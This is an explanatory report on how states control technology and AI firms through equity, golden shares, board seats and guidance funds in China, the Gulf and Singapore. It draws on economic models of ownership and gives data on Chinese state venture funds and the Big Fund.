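# State capital and control of technology firms in China, the Gulf states and Singapore

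## How a state controls a company it partly owns

State capital in technology firms is public money that governments put into chipmakers, internet platforms and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) in exchange for shares. Singapore and the Gulf states mostly invest through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned funds that hold companies and other assets. Examples are Temasek in Singapore, Mubadala in Abu Dhabi and the Public Investment Fund in Saudi Arabia. China relies heavily on government guidance funds, which start with money from a government body and then raise other capital for industries the state favours. A state-backed developer is an AI developer in which a state or a state-owned body holds any equity, whether that is 1 percent or the whole company. The term is therefore of little use without the size of the stake and the rights that come with it.

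State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to data from Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). State shareholding long predates the current investment in AI. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998) traced the ultimate owners of the twenty largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies in the mid-1990s. States controlled 18 percent of these companies overall and 45 percent of those in Singapore.

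People disagree about how a state's shares affect a company. A partly state-owned developer might test its models for danger more carefully or less carefully. It might publish more of its work or keep it within the country, and it might serve different users on different terms. The shares might also have no effect beyond that of existing laws and markets.

### Profits and votes

An ordinary share carries both cash-flow rights and control rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the owner to a fraction of the firm's profits and sale value. Control rights are the power to make decisions through votes, board seats, vetoes or appointments. Company lawyers can separate the two, usually through a chain of companies.

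Suppose a state fund owns 51 percent of a holding company, and the holding company owns 51 percent of an AI developer. The fund elects the holding company's board, and that board elects the developer's. If the developer pays out 100 million dollars, the holding company receives 51 million, and the fund receives 51 percent of that, about 26 million. The other 74 million goes to investors who cannot outvote the fund. Adding a third company to the chain, also 51 percent owned, would cut the fund's share to about 13 million, but the fund would still control the developer.

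In *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) give the general rule that an owner's cash-flow share is the product of the stakes down the chain. That share can be made as small as the owner likes by adding companies to the chain. A single firm can also separate control from cash-flow rights by issuing shares with unequal votes. Investor, the holding company of Sweden's Wallenberg family, once held about 95 percent of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux with less than 7 percent of the equity. La Porta and colleagues found that 26 percent of large firms with a controlling owner were controlled through pyramids, and concluded that pyramids separate cash-flow rights from control more than unequal votes do.

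The gap matters because it distorts choices. Say the controller has to pick between two projects. Project Y has the higher total value, $V_Y$. Project X has a lower total value, $V_X$, but gives the controller some extra benefit $\Delta B$ that the other shareholders do not share. A controller with a fraction $\alpha$ of the cash flow will pick the worse project whenever

$$V_Y - V_X < \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta B.$$

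If project X gives its controller an extra benefit worth 3 percent of the project's value, a controller with half the cash flow will choose X over a better project only if that project is worth less than 3 percent more. A controller with a tenth of the cash flow will choose X even if the better project is worth up to 27 percent more. For the state fund in the 51-51 chain, the threshold is about 8.5 percent.

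Bebchuk and colleagues had family conglomerates in mind, where the extra benefit of control comes from self-dealing. A government's extra benefit would more likely be political, such as a data centre in a favoured province, a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects, or the prestige of a national champion. A government also taxes the developer's profits, so its financial interest is somewhat larger than its shareholding alone.

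La Porta and colleagues treated 20 percent of the votes as control, because that is usually enough when the other shareholders are scattered. That rule is hard to apply in China. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines state equity in the fifteen companies that China's science ministry had named as AI national champions. The average of 6.17 percent is misleading because ten of the fifteen had no state equity and one, the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, had 41.6 percent. The figures also cover only parent companies, so they omit stakes in subsidiaries, such as those a state body has bought at Tencent and Alibaba.

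### The levers

The simplest way for a state to control a company it partly owns is to vote its shares. A majority of votes elects the board. Mergers and changes to the company's constitution need two-thirds of the votes cast in China and three-quarters in Singapore, so a shareholder with a large minority of the votes can block them but cannot pass anything alone.

Board seats give a state more influence than its share of the votes would. When the state-owned operator China Mobile bought into iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, for a planned 15 percent, the deal required iFlytek to set up a strategy committee under its board, with at least one member nominated by China Mobile's subsidiary. The committee advises on long-term plans, large investments and research priorities. At the insurer Ping An, another national champion, a Shenzhen city investment company owns 5.29 percent. The investment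 company's chairman, who is also its Communist Party secretary, sits on Ping An's strategy and investment committee. Ping An reported adopting all of the committee's suggestions in 2024. Cheng and Lim take that as a sign of the committee's influence, but companies tend to write such things about their committees, and we can learn little from it about what the state's representative asked for.

A state can veto some of a company's decisions while owning almost none of its equity. In China, a special management share, or golden share, is a stake of about 1 percent that a state body holds together with a board seat or the right to block certain decisions, such as the choice of executives or the direction of investment. The stake earns its holder almost no profit, so $\alpha$ in the formula above is close to zero and the holder has little financial reason to care whether the firm does well.

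A state that invests through a fund can supply much of the money but have few formal powers. Many state investments go through a limited partnership, a fund in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners supply money without running it. A city government might provide most of a fund's capital as a limited partner and have no vote on any single purchase. Its influence comes from the contract it signed at the start, which can name the eligible industries, require a share of the money to stay in the city, or reserve a seat on the investment committee. These contracts are seldom public, so outsiders often cannot tell what the state can do through such a fund.

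A state can also control a company through the choice of its executives. A majority owner can hire and fire the chief executive, and formal instructions become unnecessary where the same officials serve in government and chair the company. Personal ties can give the state some of this control even when it owns no shares. Cheng and Lim cite a count by the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng, who found that only five of China's top hundred private companies had a founder or controller without formal ties to the party-state.

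The state's other means of control do not require it to own shares. A regulator can withhold the licence that a service needs before it opens to the public. A ministry can be a developer's largest customer. Governments can decide who receives scarce AI chips, and they often own the power company that a data centre depends on. Cheng and Lim add subsidies, tax relief, land-use rights and lenient enforcement, which Chinese local governments offer to firms that follow national plans. These other means make the effect of ownership hard to isolate. If a developer with a state stake censors its chatbot, the cause may be the stake or the licence.

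### Gaps in the contract

Who owns a developer matters even when the government can write safety rules, because the owner decides whatever the rules leave open. The best-known argument for this is in *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), which examines when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor. If a contract covered every eventuality, the choice would make no difference, because the government could set the same terms for an employee as for a contractor. Real contracts have gaps, and Hart, Shleifer and Vishny call the owner's power to decide in those gaps residual control. They treat regulation as another incomplete contract.

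Their model has one manager running one facility, a prison in the main example. The manager can put effort $e$ into savings, which lower costs by $c(e)$ but also lower quality by $b(e)$. He can put effort $i$ into improvements, which raise quality by $\beta(i)$ after their cost. Government and manager can both see the results, but neither could prove them in court, so no contract can reward the improvements or forbid the savings. For society as a whole the right amount of each effort is the point where one more unit brings exactly one unit of net benefit:

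$$c'(e) - b'(e) = 1, \qquad \beta'(i) = 1.$$

A private owner can cut costs without permission. He keeps all the savings $c(e)$ while the public bears the harm $b(e)$, so he cuts until $c'(e) = 1$, which is too far. He has to ask the government for more money for improvements. The two split the gain $\beta(i)$ evenly, so he works on improvements only until $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta'(i) = 1$, which is too little.

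A manager on the public payroll needs the government's approval for either change, since the government owns the building. The damage $b(e)$ now enters the bargaining, and the reckless savings stop. But he gets at most half of any net gain, and less if the government can keep his ideas and replace him. Write $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for the part of the gain that depends on his staying. His effort then satisfies

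$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(c'(e) - b'(e)\right) = 1, \qquad \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\beta'(i) = 1,$$

which is too little of both. Costs always come out lower under the private owner. Quality can come out higher or lower, since he cuts more and also improves at least as much.

The size of the damage largely decides which arrangement is better. As an illustration, let $c(e) = 2\sqrt{e}$ and $\beta(i) = 2\sqrt{i}$, and suppose that every dollar saved destroys either 10 cents' or 80 cents' worth of quality. The total gain over the basic service is then:

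| Quality lost per dollar saved | Best possible | Private owner | State owner, irreplaceable manager ($\lambda = 1$) | State owner, replaceable manager ($\lambda = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.36 | 0.79 |
| 80 cents | 1.04 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

When cost cuts do little harm, a private owner does better than even the best public manager. When they do a lot of harm, that harm cancels most of the value the private owner creates, and the state does better even with a weakly motivated manager.

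Hart and colleagues thought prisons belonged in the lower row, but they had little evidence. In a Tennessee evaluation, the private prison reported 214 injuries over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The evaluation covered only those three prisons, and they may have counted injuries differently. Hart and colleagues assigned weapons to private suppliers because invention matters a great deal in weapons and a buyer can specify what a weapon must do.

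Frontier AI resembles both prisons and weapons procurement. As in the prison case, a developer can save money in ways that could harm people who have no contract with anyone. It can shorten its red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures, or spend less on security around the model's weights. But AI also needs new safety methods, and in the economic model, a private owner has the stronger incentive to invent them. The more of an AI model's dangerous behaviour a regulator can specify and test in advance, the closer AI comes to weapons procurement and the weaker the case for a state owner.

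Hart and colleagues show that if customers can judge quality and switch suppliers, a private owner loses business when his cost cuts lower quality. Competition gives less protection to people who aren't customers. A company loses users if its chatbot gives wrong answers, but it may lose none if the chatbot helps one user attack a stranger.

The model also has no case between public and private ownership. In it, ownership affects safety only through the owner's right to approve changes. A state with 3 percent of the profits and no veto should therefore have no effect on safety, while a state with a 1 percent golden share might have some, if its veto covers decisions that affect safety. Most counts of state ownership get this backwards because they rank firms by equity.

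### Owners with other aims

The discussion so far has assumed a benevolent state. Two of the same three economists had already written a much less flattering account. *Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) starts from the observation that politicians use state firms to win support. Its examples include an Italian state steel company with plants that never produced anything and only kept people on the payroll, and the Concorde, which French politicians wanted but few airlines did. Its point about pollution bears directly on safety. If public ownership protected the public from harms that no contract covers, state firms should pollute less than private ones, but in Eastern Europe they were often the worst polluters.

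In their model a politician wants a firm to employ $L$ unneeded workers at wage $w$ and may pay it a subsidy $t$ to do so. If private shareholders own a fraction $p$ of the firm and the treasury owns the rest, the net cost to the treasury is

$$T = p\,t + (1-p)\,wL.$$

If the subsidy exactly covers the extra wages, so that $t = wL$, then $T = wL$ for any $p$. The treasury therefore pays the same for the favour whether the firm is private or state-owned. This arithmetic also applies to AI, where the favour might be building a domestic data centre or making a model refuse certain questions instead of employing surplus workers.

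Who controls the firm does matter, at least where managers and politicians do not trade bribes. When politicians hand control to managers, the firm becomes more efficient. Once managers have control, the split of profits between the treasury and private owners no longer matters, with one exception that Shleifer and Vishny add later. Governments find it awkward to subsidise a profitable company, so a profitable private firm is harder to influence with subsidies than an AI start-up that loses money every month.

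The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint, which a firm has when it can expect somebody, usually the state, to cover its losses, so that running out of money no longer disciplines it. According to Guriev's *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, rescues continue because an official who privatises a failing firm has to admit the loss, so he keeps it alive and gambles on a recovery. This gives the firm an advantage over private rivals that nobody would rescue. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* connects this with the prison model, in which Hart and colleagues assume that public managers are easier to replace. The paper instead explains public managers' weak incentives by their lack of control rights and the government's rational decision to soften their budgets.

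A soft budget could improve or worsen safety, because it removes both the commercial pressure to launch before testing is finished and the fear that a scandal will bankrupt the company.

### Three outcomes to observe

Safety leaves the clearest paper trail. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks and for acting on the results. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Three of them come from the countries at issue here: Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Under the text in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories undertake to:

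- assess the risks of a model before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
- say how they will keep risks below the thresholds, and what they will do if a model crosses one;
- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot bring down;
- assign responsibility and resources inside the company, and tell the public how the work is going.

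The commitments are voluntary, and two of their features make state-backed firms hard to judge. They cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer well behind the leaders can say that none of its models qualify. They also give home governments a role in setting thresholds and receiving details too sensitive to publish. A state-backed developer's home government may also be its shareholder, in which case the government's oversight is not fully independent.

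*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by the evaluation group METR, includes G42 among the companies that have published a framework and Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute among those that have not. Chinese firms have a domestic alternative in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* of the China AI Industry Alliance (2024). The seventeen initial signatories included Zhipu, Alibaba and the state-owned operator China Mobile. Signatories promise safety teams, testing before release, data protection and more transparency. They do not promise to publish thresholds or to hold back a model that is too dangerous, so signing is weaker evidence than publishing a framework. Scores from outside bodies that grade every developer on the same questions can partly correct for what companies choose to write about themselves.

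Openness is easier to check, because a developer either offers open weights, which anyone can download to run the model, or does not. The licence shows what users may do with the weights, and the documentation shows how much the developer discloses about training data and tests.

Deployment covers who may use a model, for what purposes, and with which content limits. Terms of service, government contracts and lists of countries where the model is available show some of this. Finding out the rest requires asking the model questions.

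The theories part ways on all three:

| If the state is... | Safety | Openness | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| a careful owner (Hart and colleagues) | Fewer skipped tests, few new methods | Fewer open weights, since misuse counts as a cost | Later launches |
| a politician (Shleifer and Vishny) | Effort goes first to what rulers fear, such as forbidden content | Open or closed as policy requires | Government users first, and content limits stricter than the law's |
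| a rescuer (Kornai, Guriev) | Money for testing, little pressure to do it | Open weights, since nobody has to earn back the training bill | Prices below cost, and weak products that survive |
| irrelevant as an owner | Depends on regulation and distance from the frontier | Depends on market position and the founder's views | Depends on licensing law and chip supply |

The politician's row is too flexible about openness. Some governments want their models used worldwide and others want them closely guarded, and the theory can explain either choice after the fact. It predicts a choice only if one first establishes what the government wanted.

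The explanation in the last row is the main one to rule out, and the best test is a comparison within one country. Zhipu, which has state shareholders, and a Chinese rival without any answer to the same regulator and face the same limits on foreign chips. A consistent difference between these two kinds of firm would therefore be evidence that ownership matters, especially if it appeared soon after the state bought in. Even then, the causation could run the other way, because an official looking for a safe investment may well choose a developer that was already doing what he wanted.

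## China's government guidance funds

Chinese governments usually buy into technology firms through intermediaries. A ministry or city puts public money into a guidance fund, which invests alongside others in smaller funds, whose managers buy the shares. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found that 73 percent of the money passed through at least one intermediate fund before it reached a company. Officials who want something from a chip designer or an AI developer therefore seldom have a shareholder vote and instead rely on their contract with a fund manager, who has a contract with the firm.

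### From the ministry to the firm

The government body behind a guidance fund sets a fundraising target and pays part of it from its budget. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), which draws on hundreds of Chinese-language policies, audits and interviews, reports that most funds aim to raise 70 to 80 percent of the target from other investors. Officials call this outside money "social capital". Much of it comes from state-owned companies and state banks, so a fund can triple its budget money without any private investors. Beraja and colleagues put the government's contribution higher, at more than half. The two accounts may describe different funds.

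Some guidance funds buy shares in companies directly. Others act as parent funds and put money into sub-funds, which may pass it on again. The national venture capital guidance fund, which began in 2025, has three tiers. Kwan's *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital* describes them as a parent fund, three regional funds (for the Beijing area, the Yangtze delta and the area around Guangdong and Hong Kong) and many sub-funds. The parent fund has 100 billion yuan, about 14 billion dollars, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026) puts the expected total at 1 trillion yuan, with outside investors making up the difference. If the regional funds and the sub-funds each raise a little over two yuan from outsiders for every yuan they receive from the tier above, one yuan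 from the parent fund becomes ten in the sub-funds.

A parent guidance fund is often only a minority limited partner in the funds below it, so each extra tier adds outside capital but weakens the parent's control over the final investments. A pyramid of holding companies has a similar structure, but it lets the owner at the top control more companies with the same capital.

Formally, the sponsor writes the fund's purpose into the partnership agreement, the parent fund's managers choose the sub-funds, and each sub-fund's general partner chooses the companies. In practice, Luong and colleagues found, officials and government-appointed expert committees influence individual investments to varying degrees. Wang, who interviewed private investors and former state-company employees in China, reports that some parent funds make sub-fund managers clear every decision with them, and that some veto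 or pick companies themselves. Kwan describes deals that pass the investment committee and then wait for several government agencies, sometimes until the opportunity has gone.

The professional managers who invest the money often work for the state too. State-owned management companies managed about 70 percent of the money in Chinese venture and private-equity funds at the end of 2025, according to Kwan. The best known of these companies is Shenzhen Capital Group, which the Shenzhen city government founded in 1999 and which has invested in more than 1,700 companies.

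### What the contracts demand

A city that puts money into a sub-fund usually wants local business in return, so the contract sets a reinvestment quota (*fantou*) that requires the manager to invest some multiple of the city's money in local companies. If a city supplies 300 million yuan of a 1-billion-yuan fund and sets the multiple at 1.5, the manager must invest 450 million yuan in the city, nearly half the fund, even if the city has too few companies worth backing. The manager can also meet the quota by persuading a company from elsewhere to open a factory, research centre or headquarters there.

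Hefei, a city in eastern China, made the same bargain without a fund manager. Its investment company put money into the display maker BOE and the electric-car maker NIO when both were in financial trouble, and required them to move production lines or headquarters to Hefei. Kwan credits the policy with helping to build the world's largest base for making display panels.

The robot-vacuum maker Dreame is a less successful example. Caixin's *Dreame Controversy Shines Spotlight on China's State-Backed Funding Model* (2026) reports that Skyworks, the venture firm at the centre of Dreame's financing, manages 16 government-backed funds with about 17.7 billion yuan committed. Dreame's founder, Yu Hao, talked of an ecosystem worth a hundred trillion dollars that would include cars, semiconductors and satellites. Skyworks also backed bottled water, milk tea and snacks. Its manager, Lei Ming, said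 that consumer projects made up less than a tenth of the investments and often met requests from local governments. One state-backed investor told Caixin that Dreame had seemed safer than an unprofitable AI start-up.

By June 2026 government agencies and banks were making inquiries, and Dreame had cut its plans back to four areas. Ge's *Chinese Vacuum Maker Dreame's Once-Hyped Car Project Shows Signs of Having Stalled* describes a reporter's visit in August to the car division's offices, where more than two-thirds of the desks on one floor were empty. Yet 13 of the 16 funds had already met their reinvestment quotas. Such quotas measure whether money arrived and premises opened, both of which can happen without the company ever selling the product.

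Other terms determine who bears the losses. To attract private investors, governments often agree that when the fund sells its holdings, the private partners will first receive their capital and a fixed return, and the state partners will get the remainder. The private stake is then close to a bond, and the state's gain or loss depends on the sale price. In the example above, suppose private investors supplied the other 700 million yuan on a promise of 6 percent a year for five years, so they are due 910 million. If the fund sells everything for 1.1 billion, an overall gain of 10 percent, the city gets 190 million and loses more than a third of its investment. If the fund sells for 2 billion, the city gets 1.09 billion.

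City officials are poorly placed to take this risk. State investors have a duty to preserve and increase the value of state assets, and an official whose fund loses money may have to answer for the loss. Kwan argues that this is why state managers prefer larger, later-stage companies to young ones. Chambers' *Alternative Funds 2025* (2025), a lawyers' guide, also attributes the funds' caution to close supervision of state assets. Skyworks offered its government investors an unusual "super anti-dilution" clause, which raises the government's share of a new venture if the venture's valuation falls.

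The most common protection for investors is the buyback clause, which requires a company to repurchase an investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for listing on a stock exchange. According to Wang, more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain one, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. As listings have become harder, investors have pursued founders' own assets and had founders who cannot pay added to a national blacklist of debtors. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court gives investors six months to use the right once a company misses its target, so each investor has a reason to demand its money before the others do.

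A state fund with a closing date and a buyback clause asks for its money back just when the firm is weakest, and Kwan notes that state fund managers often feel compelled to do so. This is nearly the opposite of Kornai's soft budget constraint, in which a state owner keeps a failing firm alive. Guidance funds nominally last 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five years and, according to Wang, choose investments that will show progress before their next review.

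An AI developer with this kind of investor has a strong incentive to release products and earn revenue on schedule. The terms described by Kwan, Wang and Caixin do not cover how companies test their technology or whether they publish it.

### How much money

Luong and colleagues counted 1,741 guidance funds in early 2020, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan against combined targets of 11 trillion. By the end of 2024, according to Wang, there were 2,178 funds with 7.7 trillion yuan committed. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi cites an estimate of more than 2,100 funds at the end of 2025, with targets a little above 11 trillion yuan. The counts may not be fully comparable, because some leave out partnerships that build infrastructure. Without those, Wang's figures for 2024 fall to 2,023 funds and 6.44 trillion yuan.

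Investors in a fund commit a sum and pay it in as the manager calls for it, so some of the committed money may not have been paid in yet. Investors had committed nearly 20 billion yuan to the original 16 funds around Dreame and two others, but had paid in less than 7 billion.

Guidance funds are part of a larger pool of state capital. Kwan distinguishes them from city investment companies like Hefei's, which also borrow and invest for themselves, and from state-owned enterprises such as China Mobile that run their own venture arms. Chen's figure for 2025, more than 90 percent, covers all of these investors. Estimates for 2024 range from Wang's 82 percent of new contributions to Caixin's 88.8 percent of commitments.

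The state's share grew partly because other investors pulled back. Foreign investors supplied 91 percent of the capital that Chinese venture and private-equity funds raised in 2006 and 2 percent in 2025, according to Kwan. Wang adds that new rules in 2018 restricted the wealth-management products that had been the largest domestic source of private money, and that Beijing's campaign against internet companies in 2021 made it harder for investors to exit. Venture fundraising in 2024 was the lowest in almost a decade. Because the market shrank, the state's 90 percent share is weaker evidence of a surge in state spending than it looks.

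### Where the money goes and what follows it

Beraja and colleagues matched lists of government funds from two commercial databases to Tianyancha, which has more than 80 million Chinese business registrations and includes each company's shareholders. When one fund had invested in another, they followed the money through up to four layers, until they had linked more than 90 percent of it to companies that produce goods or services. Their data cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies between 2000 and 2023. The government funds had $912 billion in capital. For comparison, they also collected data on 331,302 private investments.

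Beraja and colleagues identified AI firms by searching registered business descriptions for terms such as machine learning, facial recognition, robotics and big data. The search found about 1.4 million firms, of which government funds had invested in only 9,623. Readers of SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the study, could easily conclude that all 1.4 million received money. The 9,623 firms received 184 billion dollars, which the study gives as 23 percent of the funds' investment. Private funds put 21 percent of their money into AI. The 23 percent figure implies that government funds invested a total nearer 800 billion dollars than 912 billion, probably because some of the capital never reached a company that the researchers could identify.

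Government funds are spread much more evenly across provinces than private funds, which cluster in the rich coastal provinces and are almost absent from some poorer ones. Poorer provinces have a larger share of government money than of AI firms, and more of that money comes from the firm's own local government. Beraja and colleagues see this as filling a gap, since China restricts where people can move and not every founder can go to Beijing or Shanghai.

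They measured performance by counting each firm's software products before its first investment and again at the end of 2023. They compared firms with the same founding year and province, and in the second and third rows below they also adjusted for each firm's age and earlier output.

| Difference from AI firms without venture money | Government-backed | Privately backed |
|---|---|---|
| Software products before the investment | +1.1 | +3.1 |
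| Software products by the end of 2023 | +6.3 | +14.4 |
| Growth in software products since the investment | +507 points | +380 points |

Government funds chose firms with a weaker record than private funds did, but those firms then grew faster in percentage terms. Beraja and colleagues regard this result as hard to reconcile with theories in which public investors mostly waste money or reward friends. However, percentage growth makes the government funds look better because their firms started from a lower base. A firm that goes from one product to six has grown by 500 percent, while one that goes from three to twelve has grown by only 300 percent. In absolute terms, the privately backed firms' lead more than doubled.

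The comparison group is also weak. The average firm among the 1.4 million had produced less than one piece of software by 2023, so outperforming it proves little about a fund's judgement. Funds may also have picked companies that were about to grow anyway. Beraja and colleagues write that more evidence is needed to show whether the returns justify the cost.

Local funds seem to have useful knowledge of local firms. Firms backed by a hometown government fund had about the same output before the investment as firms backed by a government fund from elsewhere. By 2023, the hometown-backed firms had produced 1.7 more pieces of software than the others. The average for all government-backed AI firms was 19.5. The hometown advantage was larger for private funds, at 4.8 pieces.

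Of the AI firms in the study, 4,115 had received both government and private investment, and the government invested first in 71 percent of those cases. Among 6,679 firms whose first investor was a government fund, a little over half went on to raise private money. Compared with firms backed by another place's government through an intermediate fund, the chance was 21 percentage points higher if the hometown government had bought shares directly, 17 points higher if another place's government had done so, and 7 points higher if the hometown government had invested through an intermediate fund. The effect of direct hometown investment was 23 points for firms that had produced little software and 14 points for firms that had produced more.

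Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors respond to a government's explicit choice of a firm and much less to government money itself. The reason is less clear. Investors may think officials have recognised a good company. They may also expect the company to get land, subsidies and permits, which Kwan lists among the reasons that private investors join state funds. Beraja and colleagues allow that such government connections may play a part. Only about a fifth of government transactions with AI firms are direct, so most government investments send the weaker signal.

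*Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021), a survey of the country's venture industry, reports that ventures do worse when the government wholly owns the fund manager, but that some government ownership may help a company through China's heavily regulated listing process.

### The Big Fund

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, is the national government's main vehicle for investing in semiconductors. Its investors include the finance ministry, the investment arm of China Development Bank, China Tobacco and China Mobile. It began in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan. A second phase in 2019 added 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024 added 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). Wang points out that the third phase alone comes close to the $52.7 billion that the US CHIPS and Science Act set aside for semiconductors. Part of the third phase's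 money went into a separate fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund.

The first phase of the Big Fund bought stakes along the whole supply chain, from the memory maker YMTC to the equipment maker NAURA. Its best-known holding is in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Until recently, a large part of that holding was in SMNC, a SMIC subsidiary that runs a plant in Beijing, rather than in SMIC itself. The Big Fund, Beijing city government investment vehicles and other investors together owned 49 percent of SMNC. SMIC owned the other 51 percent, so it controlled the plant while providing about half the capital.

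At the end of 2025 SMIC agreed to buy out the five minority owners of a subsidiary for 40.6 billion yuan. According to Caixin's *SMIC Buys Out Chip Unit for $5.8 Billion in Consolidation Push* (2025), the price valued the subsidiary at nearly twice its book value, and SMIC would pay with about 547 million new shares. *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, June 2026) reported that the deal gave the Big Fund that position. The deal also gave the Big Fund listed shares, which are much easier to sell than a stake in a subsidiary.

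The rank gives less power than it suggests. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) reports earnings of 8 cents a share on a profit of 677 million dollars, which implies some 8 to 9 billion shares. The new shares for all five sellers therefore come to about 6 or 7 percent of the company. SMIC's board has nine members: an executive chairman, four non-executive directors and four independent directors. Companies listed in Hong Kong commonly give non-executive seats to representatives of large shareholders. Even if the Big Fund had chosen all four non-executive directors, it would need a fifth vote to carry a decision.

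The Big Fund's third phase is repeating the arrangement that SMNC has just left. Hua Hong, another contract chipmaker, is building a plant in Wuxi, near Shanghai, for about 55,000 wafers a month. In October 2026 a Big Fund limited partnership took 15 percent of the company that will own the plant, according to *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026), a report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. An investment company with Wuxi in its name took 20 percent, a state policy-finance vehicle took 14 percent, and two Hua Hong companies hold the remaining 51 percent. Hua Hong thus runs the plant, while outside investors supply 49 percent of the owning company's 4.17 billion dollars in capital. SMIC's other large joint venture, SMSC, is also raising its capital, to 10.1 billion dollars, partly from new investors, according to The Standard's *China's SMIC to take full control of unit SMNC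 in 40.6 b yuan deal*.

Corruption investigations of its own managers have embarrassed the Big Fund. In July 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption commission announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, the former head of Sino IC Capital, the company that managed its investments. In August it announced investigations of more Sino IC managers. In May 2025 a court gave a suspended death sentence for corruption to Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group whose ventures the Big Fund had backed. The charges against him included steering business to friends.

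Bebchuk and colleagues' concern about controllers who take private benefits also applies to the handful of managers who chose which chipmakers received billions of yuan, though they owned none of the money. Few outsiders were in a position to question the price. Concentrating decisions in one national fund makes it easier to follow a plan, but it also makes each manager's favour more valuable to chipmakers.

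### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Luong and colleagues reported that guidance funds raised less than planned, left money idle, duplicated one another and avoided young companies. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued new instructions in its *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025). A year later the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and three other ministries added the first national framework for where such funds may invest. The framework has 14 measures, according to *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (Zhu, 2026), and most of its provisions address known weaknesses.

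| Failure | State Council opinions, January 2025 | National rules, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities use funds to lure firms from one another | No funds for the purpose of attracting investment; encouragement to cut or drop reinvestment quotas | Local funds to focus on upgrading local industry and on small private technology firms |
| Too many overlapping funds | State Council approval for national funds, higher-level approval for county funds, no second fund in the same field | Separate roles for national and local funds; rule-breaking funds must adjust or wind down |
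| Idle money and too many layers | Management fees generally based on money paid in or invested; limits on funds within funds | Yearly evaluation, with results tied to budgets |
| Managers who avoid risk | Judgement over the life of a fund; no liability for losses after proper checks | Emphasis on early and small investments |
| Hidden local debt | No borrowing to fund contributions; no forcing state firms or banks to pay in | No indirect increase in hidden debt; no buying of listed shares |

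Reinvestment quotas are central to the local model, but the provision on them is among the weakest. The State Council only encourages cities to reduce the quotas, and a mayor who needs new factories to show before his next posting has little reason to do so. The approval rules have more force and have become stricter. In June 2026 the State Council barred counties and districts in principle from starting new funds (Zhou 2026, *China unveils first top-level roadmap for private funds to boost innovation*) and announced curbs on excessive fund creation by state-owned enterprises.

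The protection for managers who lose money may not reassure them much either, because it coexists with a duty to preserve state assets and an anti-corruption campaign. After an investment fails, an investigator has to decide whether the checks were proper.

The annual evaluation bases 60 percent of a fund's score on how well it follows policy, according to Caixin's *China Overhauls State Investment Rules in Push for Tech, Efficiency* (2026). This may work against the effort to stop duplication, because the safest way for every local manager to score well is to invest in whatever Beijing has most recently named as a priority.

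### Steering or chasing jobs

The best evidence that the state steers investment is how quickly money follows a policy signal. In November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines calling humanoid robots a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities wrote action plans and opened funds. Unitree, a Hangzhou robot maker that had attracted little funding since 2016, soon raised nearly 1 billion yuan from investors including Shenzhen Capital Group and another state-backed fund. By Wang's count, Chinese start-ups in robotics and related fields raised money 610 times in the first nine months of 2025, and more than 150 companies had begun making humanoid robots within two years.

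Data-centre construction is evidence that local investment does not always follow Beijing's plans. A national plan called for moving heavy computing to western provinces, where electricity is cheap. Developers proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west. Many of the facilities have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and more than 100 projects have since collapsed. Local governments knew that Beijing wanted data centres, but they built them where their own budgets and careers would benefit. Many were looking for new income after the property slump cut their land sales. Mathrubhumi cites analysts who doubt that local officials can judge start-ups as a venture capitalist would.

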